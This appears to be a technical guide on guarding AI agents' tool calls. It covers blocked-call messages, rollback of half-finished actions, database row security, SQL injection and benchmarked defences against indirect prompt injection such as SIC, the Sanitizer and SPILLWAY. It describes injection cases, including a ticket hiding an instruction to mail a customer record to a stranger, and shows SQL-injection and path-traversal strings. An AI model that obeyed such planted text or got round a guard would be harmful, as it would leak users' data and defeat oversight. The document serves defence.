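When a guard blocks a call, the message it returns is often the agent's only information about what went wrong. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites evidence that the wording of tool errors affects how agents recover, and that agents treat an empty result as real data. A guard that blocks `find_customer` should therefore never return an empty list.

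Several recent designs agree on the main contents. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), the message for a malformed call should state that nothing ran, why, and how to send the call again. *Environment Steering* (2026) adds the place where the correct value can be found. For an update with the wrong ID, the shop's guard could return:

```text
NOT RUN: update_customer changed no records.
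Reason: customer_id C-4471 does not match the find_customer result.
Next step: copy customer_id from that result and send the call again.
Do not make this change with another tool. If the record looks wrong, ask the user.
```

The last line matters because a general instruction to continue can encourage the agent to work around the block. Progent's default message gives the reason and repeats the user's task, which helps an agent return to its work after an injection. But it also asks the agent to "try other tools or arguments", which is poor advice when the goal itself is forbidden. Anthropic's message tells the agent to find a safer path and not to work around the block.

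The reason given for a block can also reveal too much. *Causality Laundering* (2026) points out that if a missing file returns "file not found", then "permission denied" reveals that the file exists, and that an injected instruction could have the agent email that fact to an attacker. The message should explain the rule without confirming anything about data the agent isn't allowed to read.

### Stopping halfway through a sequence

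When a guard blocks a call, earlier calls in the same task may already have run. Suppose a customer asks to move £40 of store credit from one account to another. The agent debits the first account, and then the guard blocks the call that would credit the second. The £40 has left the first account without reaching the second, although neither call was harmful.

A screen that wrongly flags 2% of calls would leave about 20 in every 1,000 transfers half-finished, if its errors are independent. Checking both calls before running either would avoid most of these cases. Better still, the shop could offer a single `transfer_credit` tool that makes both changes in one database transaction, so that both take effect or neither does.

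This is harder when the steps involve different companies. *Atomix* (2026) describes a trip with a refundable flight hold, a hotel reservation that costs money to cancel, and a confirmation email that nobody can unsend. If the flight fails, the software should abandon the whole booking, so the email must wait until everything else has succeeded. *Cordon* (2026) applies this idea to a whole task. It makes reversible local changes, holds back external effects, and checks everything together. Then it either releases the effects or undoes the local changes. But a held call can't return a real result, so this doesn't work if the agent needs a booking number before its next step.

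If a step has already taken effect, the remaining option is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as crediting the £40 back. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that compensation needs its own permissions, can fail, and may not reverse every consequence. A guard could also block it, so *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a policy which authorises an action should also authorise its compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns against leaving the reversal to a language model, which has to infer the necessary data from the conversation and the tool descriptions. The shop's developer should define the reversing call in advance and have the guard's software run it with the recorded account and amount.

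Before compensating, the software has to know whether the credit went through. If a network error follows the credit request, the service may still have made the change and lost only the reply. In that case, crediting the £40 back would pay it out twice. The guard should report the outcome as unknown, and the software should check both balances before it repeats or reverses anything.

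## Database queries: narrowing them or refusing them

A database can make the last check on a query because it receives the query in its final form and can identify the account that sent it. If the query would return more than the user may see, the database can narrow it or refuse it. Rizvi, Mendelzon, Sudarshan and Roy named these approaches the Truman and non-Truman models in 2004. In the Truman model, the database silently adds a restriction and runs the narrower query. The name comes from *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his world is a television set. In the non-Truman model, the database either runs the query unchanged or rejects it.

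### An average over the wrong rows

Suppose six students sat an exam, and each tutor may see only the grades of their own students.

| student | tutor | grade |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Hall | 82 |
| 12 | Hall | 78 |
| 13 | Singh | 55 |
| 14 | Singh | 49 |
| 15 | Moss | 52 |
| 16 | Moss | 44 |

Hall asks an agent for the average grade in the exam. The agent, which has Hall's permissions, writes this query:

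```sql
SELECT avg(grade) FROM grades;
```

The correct answer is 60. A database that follows the Truman model adds a condition before running the query:

```sql
SELECT avg(grade) FROM grades WHERE tutor = 'Hall';
```

This returns 80. The agent receives only that number, with no sign that four rows are missing, and tells Hall that the exam average was 80. *Access Control by Query Modification* (Byun, 2004) summarises Rizvi and colleagues' version of this example, in which a student asks for the average of all grades and gets the average of her own.

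If the agent acts on the wrong figure, its later actions can be wrong too. Suppose Hall asks it to email her students who scored below average. The agent compares their grades with 80 and emails student 12, who scored 78, which is 18 points above the true average. A guard on the email tool would allow the message, because Hall may write to student 12 and the message quotes the figure that the database returned. If the department holds a revision class whenever the average is below 65, the agent also won't schedule it.

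Transparency doesn't rule out this kind of rewriting, since it protects only requests that already obeyed the policy. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2007), in *On the Correctness Criteria of Fine-Grained Access Control in Relational Databases*, propose a stricter test for queries that read data. A restricted answer may contain less than the full answer, but it must not contain anything false. If D is the database, P the policy and Q the query, the restricted answer A must satisfy

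A(D, P, Q) ⊑ S(D, Q)

where S is the answer without restrictions and ⊑ means "contains no information beyond". Wang and colleagues call this soundness, a different property from soundness in the theory of enforcement. A list of grades passes the test, because Hall gets two of the six rows and both are real. The average fails, because 80 is not the average that the query asked for. Silent narrowing therefore suits lists better than averages, totals and counts, although an agent can still go wrong by counting the rows in a narrowed list.

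### Refusing the query

In the non-Truman model, an administrator defines authorisation views, which are stored queries that describe what each user may see. Hall's view, V, contains the rows where the tutor is Hall. Her query Q is valid if some query Q′ that uses only V would always give the same result:

∃Q′ ∀D : Q(D) = Q′(V(D))

The database allows a query for the average grade of Hall's own students but rejects one for the average of all students, because a change to student 16's grade would change that average without changing anything in Hall's view. The agent gets an error and can then offer Hall the average for her own students, correctly labeled.

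Some queries are valid only for the current data. In Byun's example, a policy allows access to the average grade for any course with more than ten students, so a query for course 101's average is valid only while more than ten students are enrolled.

This model also blocks some permitted queries, because no program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they are equivalent. A checker that always finishes and never accepts a forbidden query must therefore reject some permitted ones.

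Permitting averages more freely can expose individual grades. Suppose the university lets anyone see an average over at least five students. Hall's agent asks for the average of all six, which is 60, and then for the average of everyone except student 16, which is 63.2. The hidden grade follows from

6 × 60 − 5 × 63.2 = 44

Byun works through the same calculation with salaries. He also describes an alternative from 1974 that prevents this leak but produces inconsistent answers. It leaves an average over the whole table unrestricted but limits an average with any condition to the permitted rows. For Hall, the plain query would return 60, but adding `WHERE grade >= 0`, which is true of every student, would change the answer to 80. A model could easily add a condition like that as a precaution.

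### What a changed condition does to a deletion

A guard that edits a query's conditions has to account for how they are combined. Dropping a condition joined by `AND` can only add rows to the result, because each condition excludes some. Dropping one joined by `OR` can only remove rows, because each condition admits some. A `NOT` around the whole expression reverses both effects.

Suppose the shop's database holds 40,000 staff notes, of which 12 are Dana's and 15,000 date from before 2024. Five are in both groups. In the table below, D stands for `customer_id = 'C-4417'` and O for `created < '2024-01-01'`. The numbers show how many notes a `DELETE` removes if every note has a customer and a date.

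| Condition | As written | D dropped | Dana's ID replaced with `NULL` |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 40,000 | 0 |
| D `AND` O | 5 | 15,000 | 0 |
| D `OR` O | 15,007 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| `NOT` (D `AND` O) | 39,995 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| `NOT` (D `OR` O) | 24,993 | 25,000 | 0 |

In the first row, the edit removes the query's only condition, so the query deletes every row in the database table, as happens when a Prisma filter is `undefined`. In the second, a staff member wanted to delete Dana's five old notes, but the edited query deletes every customer's old notes. A limit on the number of deleted rows would catch both errors, but it would miss the one in the last row. That edited query deletes only seven more notes than the original, all of them recent notes of Dana's that the original query protected.

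Adding a condition can also go wrong. SQL evaluates `AND` before `OR`, so a guard that pastes a restriction onto the end of a query may restrict only part of it:

```sql
DELETE FROM notes
WHERE created < '2024-01-01' OR archived = true
  AND customer_id = 'C-4417';
```

The restriction to Dana applies only to the archived notes, so the query still deletes all 15,000 old notes. The guard needs to put brackets around the original conditions before adding the restriction.

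### Why NULL finds nothing

In SQL, `NULL` marks a missing value. Comparing anything with `NULL` gives "unknown" instead of true or false, and a `WHERE` clause keeps only the rows for which its condition is true. So neither `customer_id = NULL` nor `customer_id <> NULL` matches any rows. To find the notes that have no customer, a query has to use `IS NULL`.

A condition can still be true when one of its comparisons is unknown: D `OR` O still deletes 15,000 notes because "unknown or true" is true. But a condition built from comparisons, `AND`, `OR` and `NOT` is true only if it would be true whether the unknown comparison were true or false. Replacing a compared value with `NULL` therefore can't make such a condition match more rows, whereas dropping the comparison can. This makes `NULL` the less dangerous edit for a deletion, although it may leave the task undone without an error.

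The guarantee fails when a query subtracts one set of rows from another. Wang and colleagues show this with a system that replaces forbidden values with `NULL`. A query finds customers under 25 by taking all customers and subtracting those aged 25 or over. Nick is 34, but his age has been replaced with `NULL`, so he doesn't match the condition "25 or over" and isn't subtracted. The correct answer contains only Jack, who is 21, but the query returns Nick as well. An agent that sent a youth discount to everyone on the list would send one to Nick.

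Wang and colleagues' repair also subtracts rows that might match. On their 2007 hardware, such queries took up to 2 seconds on tables of 10,000 rows. On tables of 100,000 rows, they took 8 or 21 seconds, depending on how often values repeated.

### PostgreSQL: hidden rows and errors

PostgreSQL, an open-source database, lets a table's owner attach row-level security policies to the table. A policy's `USING` condition hides existing rows that don't meet it, and its `WITH CHECK` condition raises an error if a command tries to store a new or changed row that doesn't meet it.

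An example in PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* lets a user named Alice read everyone's account details but change only her own. She must also choose her shell, the program that runs her commands, from an approved list.

| What Alice tries | Response | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change the administrator's name | `UPDATE 0` | None |
| Choose a shell that isn't on the list | Error | None |
| Change the stored password, with no `WHERE` clause | `UPDATE 1` | Only her own password changes |

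In the last command, silent narrowing helped by confining an update of the whole table to one row. The drawback is that an agent can't tell a forbidden record from a missing one, because PostgreSQL returns the first command's result, `UPDATE 0`, in both cases. A tool meant to change one record should treat a count of zero as a failure.

Policies also have to allow for missing values. A row stays hidden if the `USING` condition evaluates to `NULL`, according to Arch Linux's *CREATE POLICY*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual page, and the command fails if a `WITH CHECK` condition evaluates to `NULL`, according to Postgres Pro's *CREATE POLICY*. If a policy shows staff only the customers assigned to them, a customer assigned to nobody would be hidden from all staff.

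It can be hard to predict whether a command will fail or skip rows. In *Clarifying docs on nuance of select and update policies*, a developer describes an update that marks a row as deleted without removing it. The update works with `WHERE true` but raises a row-security error with `WHERE id = 1`. The second condition reads a column, so PostgreSQL also applies the policy for reading, which probably hides rows marked as deleted. An agent that responded to the error by loosening the filter to `WHERE true` would mark as deleted every row it had permission to update. In *pgsql*, a November 2025 message to a PostgreSQL mailing list, Rasheed (2025) announced a revision of the manual that lists which violations raise errors and which only skip rows.

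Row policies don't apply to every account or command. Superusers bypass them, and so do table owners by default, so an agent should use neither kind of account. `TRUNCATE`, which empties a whole table, ignores row policies, and an agent rarely needs permission to use it. A policy based on the current database user also can't distinguish between staff members if the shop's software connects through one shared account. The software then has to send the database the staff member's identity with each request.

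The agent can also learn that a hidden row exists, because checks for duplicate values cover hidden rows too. For example, if Dana's record is hidden and email addresses must be unique, an agent that tries to create another record with her address gets an error, which shows that the shop already has a customer with that address.

### Backups and `row_security = off`

A backup that omits hidden rows is worse than a backup that fails. Suppose a backup account is allowed to see only 38,000 of the 40,000 notes. With ordinary filtering, the backup finishes without an error, and nobody notices the missing 2,000 until they try to restore the data. PostgreSQL's `row_security = off` setting prevents this by making a query fail if a policy would otherwise filter the results. Despite its name, the setting doesn't give the account access to hidden rows.

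PostgreSQL's standard export program, `pg_dump`, sets `row_security` to off by default, according to its manual page. If the account has no right to bypass the row-security policies, the export stops with an error. To export only the rows the account can see, the user has to pass `--enable-row-security`.

The setting could also protect Hall from the false average, but it is cruder than Rizvi and colleagues' validity test. It rejects any query to which at least one policy would apply, according to postgresqlco.nf's reference page *row security*. Hall's query for her own students' average would therefore fail too. Any user can change the setting, so an agent that can write arbitrary SQL could respond to the error by turning filtering back on and get 80 again.

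For averages and totals, a safer design gives the agent a tool with a fixed scope, such as `average_for_my_students`. If the agent must write its own SQL, the tool can at least return the number of rows behind each figure. Hall then has a chance to notice the mistake, because the result reads "80, from 2 grades".

### Parameterised queries

Programs often build queries from values that somebody else supplied, and a value can contain SQL. Suppose the note-deletion tool inserts `customer_id` directly into the text of its query, and an attacker gets the agent to send `x' OR '1'='1` as the ID. The database receives this:

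```sql
DELETE FROM notes WHERE customer_id = 'x' OR '1'='1';
```

Like `OR 1=1`, the added condition makes the query delete all 40,000 notes. This attack is called SQL injection.

A parameterised query prevents it by sending the SQL and the value separately:

```sql
DELETE FROM notes WHERE customer_id = $1;
```

In a parameterized query, the database interprets the SQL first and then uses the value only as data. It looks for a customer whose ID is literally `x' OR '1'='1`, finds none and deletes nothing. The value stays the same, which is an advantage over filters that strip suspicious characters. A filter that removes apostrophes turns O'Brien into OBrien, and a search for the customer then fails or finds the wrong one.

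Parameters don't show that the value names the right record. If the agent sends C-4471 instead of C-4417, the query safely and correctly deletes another customer's notes. The tool can catch many such mistakes by requiring a second detail from the user's request:

```sql
DELETE FROM notes
WHERE customer_id = $1
  AND customer_id = (SELECT customer_id FROM customers WHERE email = $2);
```

If the ID and the email address belong to different customers, the query deletes nothing, and the tool can report the mismatch. The software should take the email address from the user's message, because an agent that chose the wrong customer might supply that customer's email address as well.

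Parameters also can't supply parts of a query's structure, such as a table name or an entire condition. The shop's `delete_records` accepts a whole filter, so its developer has to restrict which columns and comparisons the filter can contain. Even a value passed as a parameter can match too many rows with some operators. With `email LIKE $1`, the value `%` matches every customer who has an email address, because `LIKE` treats the percent sign as a wildcard.

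### Agents that write their own SQL

Recent research tests whether language models can respect access rules when they translate questions into SQL. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) examines whether models follow permission rules while they write a query, so that compliance doesn't depend entirely on a later filter. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) gives each role a set of permissions, Π, and asks the model to allow or deny each question. If Y* is an expert's query for the question, the correct answer is to allow it when

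Perm(Y*) ⊆ Π

where Perm(Y*) is the set of permissions the expert's query needs. This is close to the non-Truman choice, except that a language model makes the decision.

According to the benchmark paper, a model may correctly allow a legitimate question and then write SQL that unnecessarily uses a forbidden table, column or operation. The database therefore still has to check the query that runs. Permissions on tables and columns are too coarse for Hall's case, because she may read the `grade` column only for some rows.

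*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) restricts which columns the model can use as it writes the query. At each step, the software works out what role a column would play at that point in the query and prevents the model from choosing any column the policy forbids in that role. A policy can thus treat a column differently depending on whether the query displays it or only filters by it.

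This method keeps forbidden columns out of the query, but the model may substitute a permitted column that answers a different question. If Hall's agent isn't allowed to use `grade`, it could choose `predicted_grade`, and the query would return a believable average of predicted grades instead of actual ones. Software that restricts a model this way should let the model refuse when no permitted column fits the question.

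## Cleaning the text an agent reads and checking where its call goes

The model copies many of a tool call's arguments from earlier tool results, so an attacker who can write part of a result can supply the recipient of the next email or the account number of the next payment. A guard can clean the result before the model reads it, or check where the call's destination came from after the model writes the call.

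Suppose a member of the shop's staff asks the agent to deal with ticket 309. In the ticket, Dana writes that her invoice never arrived and asks the shop to send it to her accountant, office@hollis.example. Below her request she has pasted an old email chain, in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to send her customer record to audit@records.example. Both sentences ask for an email to an address that the staff member never mentioned. The next call depends on what the cleaner removes:

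| What the cleaner removes | What the agent may do next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the stranger's instruction | Send the invoice to the accountant | Correct |
| Nothing | Also send the record to the stranger | Dana's data leaks |
| Both requests | Send the invoice to Dana's own address | Wrong recipient, no error |
| Only the accountant's address, leaving a mask | Send the invoice to `[PLACEHOLDER]` | Error |

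The over-wide deletion in the third row is the one to worry about, because the agent still has a valid address for Dana and so fills in the missing information and reports success.

### Cleaning everything or only what a detector flags

A guard can rewrite every tool result, or only those a detector flags. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 harmless results, the rewriter spoils a needed value in 3% of the texts it handles, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts. Rewriting everything spoils about 30 results. Rewriting only flagged results spoils about 0.6 if the errors are independent, but any injection the detector misses reaches the model unchanged.

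In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) compared two published guards that differ in this way. They took 89 tasks for command-line agents, removed a necessary detail from each request, and put it somewhere the agent would probably look, such as a code comment, next to an irrelevant instruction. In one task, the agent has to recover a damaged database. The necessary detail is what is wrong with the file and how many records it holds, and the irrelevant instruction is to save the computer's kernel version. A good cleaner would remove the instruction and keep the detail.

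The first guard, SIC, rewrites every tool result, replacing instructions with a mask. Before rewriting, it adds a known test instruction to the text. It stops the run if that instruction survives or if a detector still finds an instruction in the rewritten text. The second guard, PromptArmor, runs a detector first and deletes instructions only from flagged results.

| Model | Guard | Tasks completed | Runs in which the agent obeyed the irrelevant note |
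|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | None | 36% | 42% |
| | SIC (rewrites everything) | 10% | 10% |
| | PromptArmor (rewrites flagged text) | 26% | 24% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | None | 27% | 40% |
| | SIC | 3% | 4% |
| | PromptArmor | 19% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None | 36% | 65% |
| | SIC | 1% | 3% |
| | PromptArmor | 28% | 43% |

Rewriting everything prevented nearly all the unwanted actions, but also most of the useful work. Rewriting only flagged text allowed more of both. Neither guard could reliably tell the two notes apart, because they are prompted to check whether a text contains instructions and aren't given the user's task. SIC's rewriter is also told to favour security over information when in doubt.

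Mavali and colleagues gave both guards the same prompts to isolate the effect of rewriting everything. But the guards also differ in that only SIC can stop a run and only SIC leaves a mask. With GPT-5.4 mini, the agent reached the planted notes in 52% of SIC runs, compared with 85% without a guard, so early stops probably account for some of the lost tasks. The irrelevant notes were harmless, and the GPT-5.4 mini guards ran only once per task. The table is therefore a better measure of how much useful text is lost to cleaning than of protection against attackers.

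A third approach is to extract what the agent needs instead of looking for what to remove. When the model decides to call a tool, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, ask it what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. A model then extracts only that data from the result. If the agent needs a date, a paragraph of instructions can't pass as one. But an attacker's email address has the same format as the accountant's, so a format check can't distinguish them. The method also works less well when the agent needs a whole text, for instance to summarise an email. Yu and colleagues then show the model only the text and check whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, they reject the text or ask the model to remove the part that triggered the call. With extraction and this check together, the average attack success rate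 over several attack types stayed below 1%.

### AgentDojo

Yu and colleagues ran their tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark used for most of the results below. It simulates four workplaces, called suites: a bank account, a Slack workspace, a travel-booking service, and an office with email, calendar and files. Each suite has its own ordinary user tasks and attacker goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same suite.

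| Suite | User tasks | Attacker goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Workspace | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| **Total** | **97** | **35** | **949** |

For each combination, AgentDojo plants the attacker's goal in something the agent will read, such as a bill or a web page. The standard attack puts each goal into the same template, a message written as if it came from the user. After the run, the benchmark checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. These checks give utility under attack and the attack success rate. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack.

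### The Minimizer and the Sanitizer

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested two guards, each a language model with a short prompt. The Minimizer edits a call's arguments before the tool runs. Given the user's task, the tool's description and the call, it removes data the tool doesn't need, which is also ToolMinimize's purpose. The Sanitizer edits the tool's result before the agent reads it. Given the user's task and the result, it rewrites the result without any instructions unrelated to the task.

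Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults in AgentDojo and published a revised version. In some tasks, the planted text replaced information the agent needed. In one, the agent must pay a bill, but the injection had overwritten the amount and the payee, so even an agent that ignored the attack would fail. Some success checks were also too strict. One required the recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right message and an extra one failed.

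The results below are for GPT-4o, averaged over the four suites, under a version of the standard attack that also names the tool to call.

| Benchmark | Guard | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 83.0% | 60.9% | 34.2% |
| | Minimizer | 70.0% | 54.9% | 13.4% |
| | Sanitizer | 67.7% | 68.0% | 0.01% |
| | Both | 58.4% | 60.5% | 0.2% |
| Revised | None | 82.0% | 72.2% | 34.3% |
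| | Minimizer | 72.6% | 64.0% | 13.6% |
| | Sanitizer | 67.1% | 72.6% | 0.01% |
| | Both | 58.4% | 66.5% | 0.0% |

On the original benchmark, the Sanitizer seems to raise the share of tasks an agent completes under attack by seven percentage points. That gain almost disappears on the revised benchmark, because the undefended agent no longer fails tasks that the injection had made impossible. The attack success rates hardly change, since the revision fixed the tasks and the scoring but didn't make the attacks harder to resist.

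The Minimizer works best against attacks that steal data. In the original Slack suite it cut attack success from 61% to 15%, but in Banking only from 38% to 22%. A payment tool needs an account number, so a guard that removes unnecessary data is unlikely to remove the attacker's account number.

The Sanitizer stops nearly every attack here, but it lowers benign utility by about 15 points, and half of that loss comes from the Slack suite. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that failed repeatedly and blamed the agent for seven and the Sanitizer's deletions for two. That doesn't fully explain the loss, because the agent should make ordinary mistakes about as often without the Sanitizer. Their headline results also include a benign utility of 74.1% with the Sanitizer, although the test without attacks should be the same in both cases. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but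 benign utility is well below 83% in both results.

In Mavali and colleagues' command-line tests, the Sanitizer kept useful notes better than SIC did, probably because it has access to the user's task. With GPT-5.4 mini, the agent completed 24% of tasks and followed the irrelevant note in 18% of runs. With the other two models, it completed only 3 to 4% of tasks, but those agents reached the notes in at most 7% of runs, so something other than poor selection of notes must have gone wrong.

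The Sanitizer uses a language model to write out the whole result again, and the model could miscopy any account number or address in it. A developer can catch this with ordinary code that extracts the numbers and addresses from both versions and rejects the cleaned text if it contains one that the original didn't.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues warn against reading too much into near-zero attack success. They think such a simple guard can do so well because the benchmarks' attacks are weak and follow rigid formats. They also attacked the Slack suite in three stages, adapting to the defence only in the last. Across all three stages, 30% of attacks succeeded against the Sanitizer, with the adaptive stage accounting for 17.5 percentage points. Against PromptArmor, 75.5% succeeded, nearly all of them before the adaptive stage. Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, made attacks too easy by giving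 the agent the attacker's tools whether or not the agent had chosen them. Without that step, attack success against an undefended GPT-4o fell from about 70% to 9%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also worry that developers will rely on a defence without understanding the conditions under which it works.

### A check that doesn't depend on spotting the attack

If a cleaner misses an instruction, a second guard can still stop the resulting call by asking where its destination came from. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, build such a check from the structure of tool results. When the shop's ticket tool returns ticket 309, the result has separate fields:

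```json
{
  "ticket_id": "309",
  "sender": "dana.reyes@example.com",
  "body": "My invoice never arrived. Please send it to office@hollis.example. ..."
}
```

The `sender` field is typed, meaning that the tool declares that it holds an email address or gives it a role such as sender, recipient or channel. The `body` field is free text. SPILLWAY reads the typed values from the tool's output before any cleaning and stores them in an index. It indexes values only from tools that read data, so the agent can't add an address to the index by writing it somewhere first. If an argument of the read call came from untrusted text, SPILLWAY indexes nothing from the result.

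When the agent writes a call, SPILLWAY collects the destinations that appear in tool results but not in the user's request. Call this set N. If I is the index and F is the set of values that appear in free text, the call passes when

N ⊆ I and N ∩ F = ∅

In words, each such destination must come from a typed field and must not also appear in free text. A destination the user entered is never in N, so it passes this test. An earlier check refuses any destination that appears in neither the request nor any result, which catches addresses the model made up.

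Some legitimate destinations fail the test, so fixed delegation rules can admit them. For example, if the user asks for an email to "Dana Reyes", the name matches all of `dana.reyes`, and the address can pass if its domain is also known. Another rule accepts an exact address from a source the user directed the agent to. The requirements for granting someone access to a workspace are stricter. The user must have named the person, and nothing can override a refusal.

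If no rule applies, a local language model may review the refusal. It answers separately whether the user's task implies this recipient and whether the user asked for this action with this content. Both answers must be yes to overturn the refusal, and a missing answer counts as no.

SPILLWAY also cleans what the agent reads, using fixed patterns instead of a model. It removes forged conversation turns, text in the format of AgentDojo's attack template, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's account has changed. It keeps the removed instructions as evidence, and the judge never considers a destination that appears in them.

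For ticket 309, these rules give the following decisions:

| Address in `to` | Where it appears | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| dana.reyes@example.com | `sender` field only | Send |
| office@hollis.example | `body` | Refuse, unless a delegation rule or the judge admits it |
| audit@records.example | `body`, in text the cleaner removed | Refuse without asking the judge, unless a delegation rule admits it |
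| dana@reyes.example | Nowhere | Refuse |

The result in the first row is fragile because email chains and signatures usually contain the sender's address. If Dana's address appears anywhere in the body, the basic test rejects even a reply to her, and whether the reply is sent then depends on a delegation rule or the judge.

The check also doesn't verify that a trusted destination is the right one. If `find_customer` returned two customers, both email addresses would be in the index, and the agent could send Dana's invoice to the other customer. The check doesn't examine the message's contents either, so an attacker's text can still reach a legitimate recipient.

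### Results on three models and four suites

Lim and colleagues ran the full original AgentDojo benchmark on GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Coder 30B and Qwen3 8B. The benchmark has four suites, so there were 12 combinations of model and suite, with 2,847 attacks in total. Under the standard template, no attack redirected an action. The table gives averages over the 12 combinations for SPILLWAY and some of the guards they ran alongside it.

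| Guard | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 41.7% | 30.5% |
| SPILLWAY | 52.2% | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| MELON | 52.6% | 31.4% | 9.4% |
| Progent | 43.7% | 37.1% | 3.1% |
| DRIFT | 46.0% | 45.3% | 1.6% |
| ROPE | 39.5% | 34.5% | 0.5% |

MELON runs the agent again with the user's task hidden, to see whether the tool results alone cause the same call. DRIFT compares each call with a plan. Whichever small model ran the agent also wrote Progent's rules, which may explain why Progent did worse here than in the GPT-4o tests by Shi and colleagues.

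ROPE is the method most similar to SPILLWAY, since it also checks where sensitive values came from. For each request, a language model decides which sources the task may use, and fixed code enforces that decision. ROPE's utility depends heavily on which model makes the decision. In a comparison on seven suites, three of them from the newer AgentDyn benchmark, ROPE averaged 46.8% utility under attack with Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.1% with GPT-4o mini. SPILLWAY averaged 54.2%, with no successful redirections, while ROPE let through 1 to 2% of attacks with either model.

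If the attacks were independent, zero successes in 2,847 attempts would put the true success rate for this one kind of attack below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The smallest suite has only 105 attacks per model, so its upper limit is 2.8%. SPILLWAY also adds little overhead. In harmless Slack tasks on Qwen3 8B, it called its judge an average of 0.43 times per task and added less than half a second.

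The average includes some losses. With Qwen3 8B on the Slack suite, benign utility fell from 62% to 48%, and utility under attack fell from 42% to 29%. With GPT-4o mini on Workspace, utility under attack rose from 40% to 86%. Cleaning probably explains much of that gain, because an agent that never reads the attacker's instruction keeps working on the user's task.

### The payment that the judge approved

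Lim and colleagues also ran parts of SPILLWAY separately on Qwen3 8B. The destination check alone let no attack through in any suite. Adding the judge without the cleaner raised utility in Banking by about four points, but the judge approved a payment to the attacker. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill, and the bill's text contained the attacker's account number, so the payment appeared to match the user's request. In AgentDojo's original version of such a task, the injection can overwrite the real payee, so the attacker's account may have been the only one in the bill. The judge also accepted an attacker's address as a meeting participant.

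When the cleaner was on, it removed the text containing the attacker's account. SPILLWAY kept that text as evidence and so refused the payment without consulting the judge, which brought attack success back to zero. If the cleaner had discarded the text, the judge would have had no record that the account came from a suspicious instruction.

This protection works only when the cleaner detects the instruction. If a new wording doesn't match its patterns, the address or account is still in free text and the basic test still refuses it, but the judge may then consider it. A developer who can't accept that risk can leave out the judge and send those refusals to a person.

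### When the attacker is the sender

SPILLWAY's main guarantee assumes that attackers can write only free text. That is a strong assumption for a shop, because anyone can open a ticket or send an email, which puts their own address in the `sender` field. A customer may also be able to edit the contact details that `find_customer` returns.

Lim and colleagues tested this case by making five Workspace emails come from the attacker's address, which put that address in the index. They ran 126 combinations on Qwen3 8B. One attack succeeded against the undefended agent, and none succeeded against SPILLWAY. The destination check refused the call in that one case only because the injected text repeated the attacker's address. The typed field gave no protection. A single effective attack provides very little evidence about what happens when attackers control typed fields. A shop should therefore index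 the sender of a public ticket only as someone who may receive a reply, never as an approved recipient of customer records.

### Fixed word lists and known patterns

SPILLWAY must identify what each tool does and which arguments are destinations. For AgentDojo, it does this with a fixed vocabulary of 54 verb prefixes, which mark tools as reading, writing, destroying or granting access, and 19 names for destination arguments. AgentDyn required six more names. A new set of tools needs its own declarations, and an undeclared destination argument may go unchecked.

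The cleaner is also fitted to known attacks, since one of its patterns matches the markers in AgentDojo's template. The destination check still worked without the cleaner, so the zero in the main results doesn't depend on that pattern, although some of the utility does depend on it.

Results on other attacks were more mixed. SPILLWAY let through none of 665 attacks from one published set. On a second set of 389, an earlier version let through between 0.7 and 1.4%, depending on the suite. Lim and colleagues then added rules for addresses and changed payees, using four of those attacks as examples, and the rate fell to zero. On two further sets that they hadn't used to write the rules, the rates were 1.4% and zero. Attacks in a fifth set, from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded 0.6% of the time. All of these tests replayed existing attacks that hadn't been adapted to SPILLWAY,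 so the rates can't be compared with the three-stage attack's 30% success rate against the Sanitizer.

The rule about changed payees also removes genuine notices. If a supplier has really changed banks, the cleaner removes the notice and the new account number, and the agent may pay the old account. A person should confirm such a change anyway, so the guard has to alert someone that it removed the notice.

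For the shop, the most important missing word might be `shipping_address`. It is inside the `changes` argument of `update_customer`, so it looks like payload, but it determines where Dana's next parcel goes. The developer would have to declare it as a destination. The guard would then accept 14 Mill Lane because the staff member typed it, and flag an address that came only from a ticket's text.

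## The order of rewriting, checking and approval

For a single email, the shop's guard might restore placeholders, remove a phone number, check the recipient and ask a member of staff for approval. Even if every step works, the wrong message can go out if the guard makes a change after the check that would have caught it. The guard therefore has to run its last check on the exact call that will be executed.

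### Why the last check follows the last change

Let c be the call the model writes, r(c) the rewritten call that runs, and V the check. A guard that checks before rewriting knows only that c passes. This is enough only if

V(c) = pass ⇒ V(r(c)) = pass

for every call c. Sometimes it is. Removing a phone number from the body of an email can't break a rule about who may receive the email. But a developer would have to establish this for every pair of rewrite and rule. Five rewrites and 20 rules make 100 pairs, and each needs another look whenever its rewrite or rule changes. Checking r(c) avoids the question.

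Suppose the shop's agent may read files only in a folder named `exports`. In a path, `..` means the folder above, so the guard refuses any path that has a part named `..`. As a precaution, it also deletes the text `../` wherever it occurs. An attacker gets the agent to request `exports/....//payroll.csv`.

| Order | Path that the guard checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
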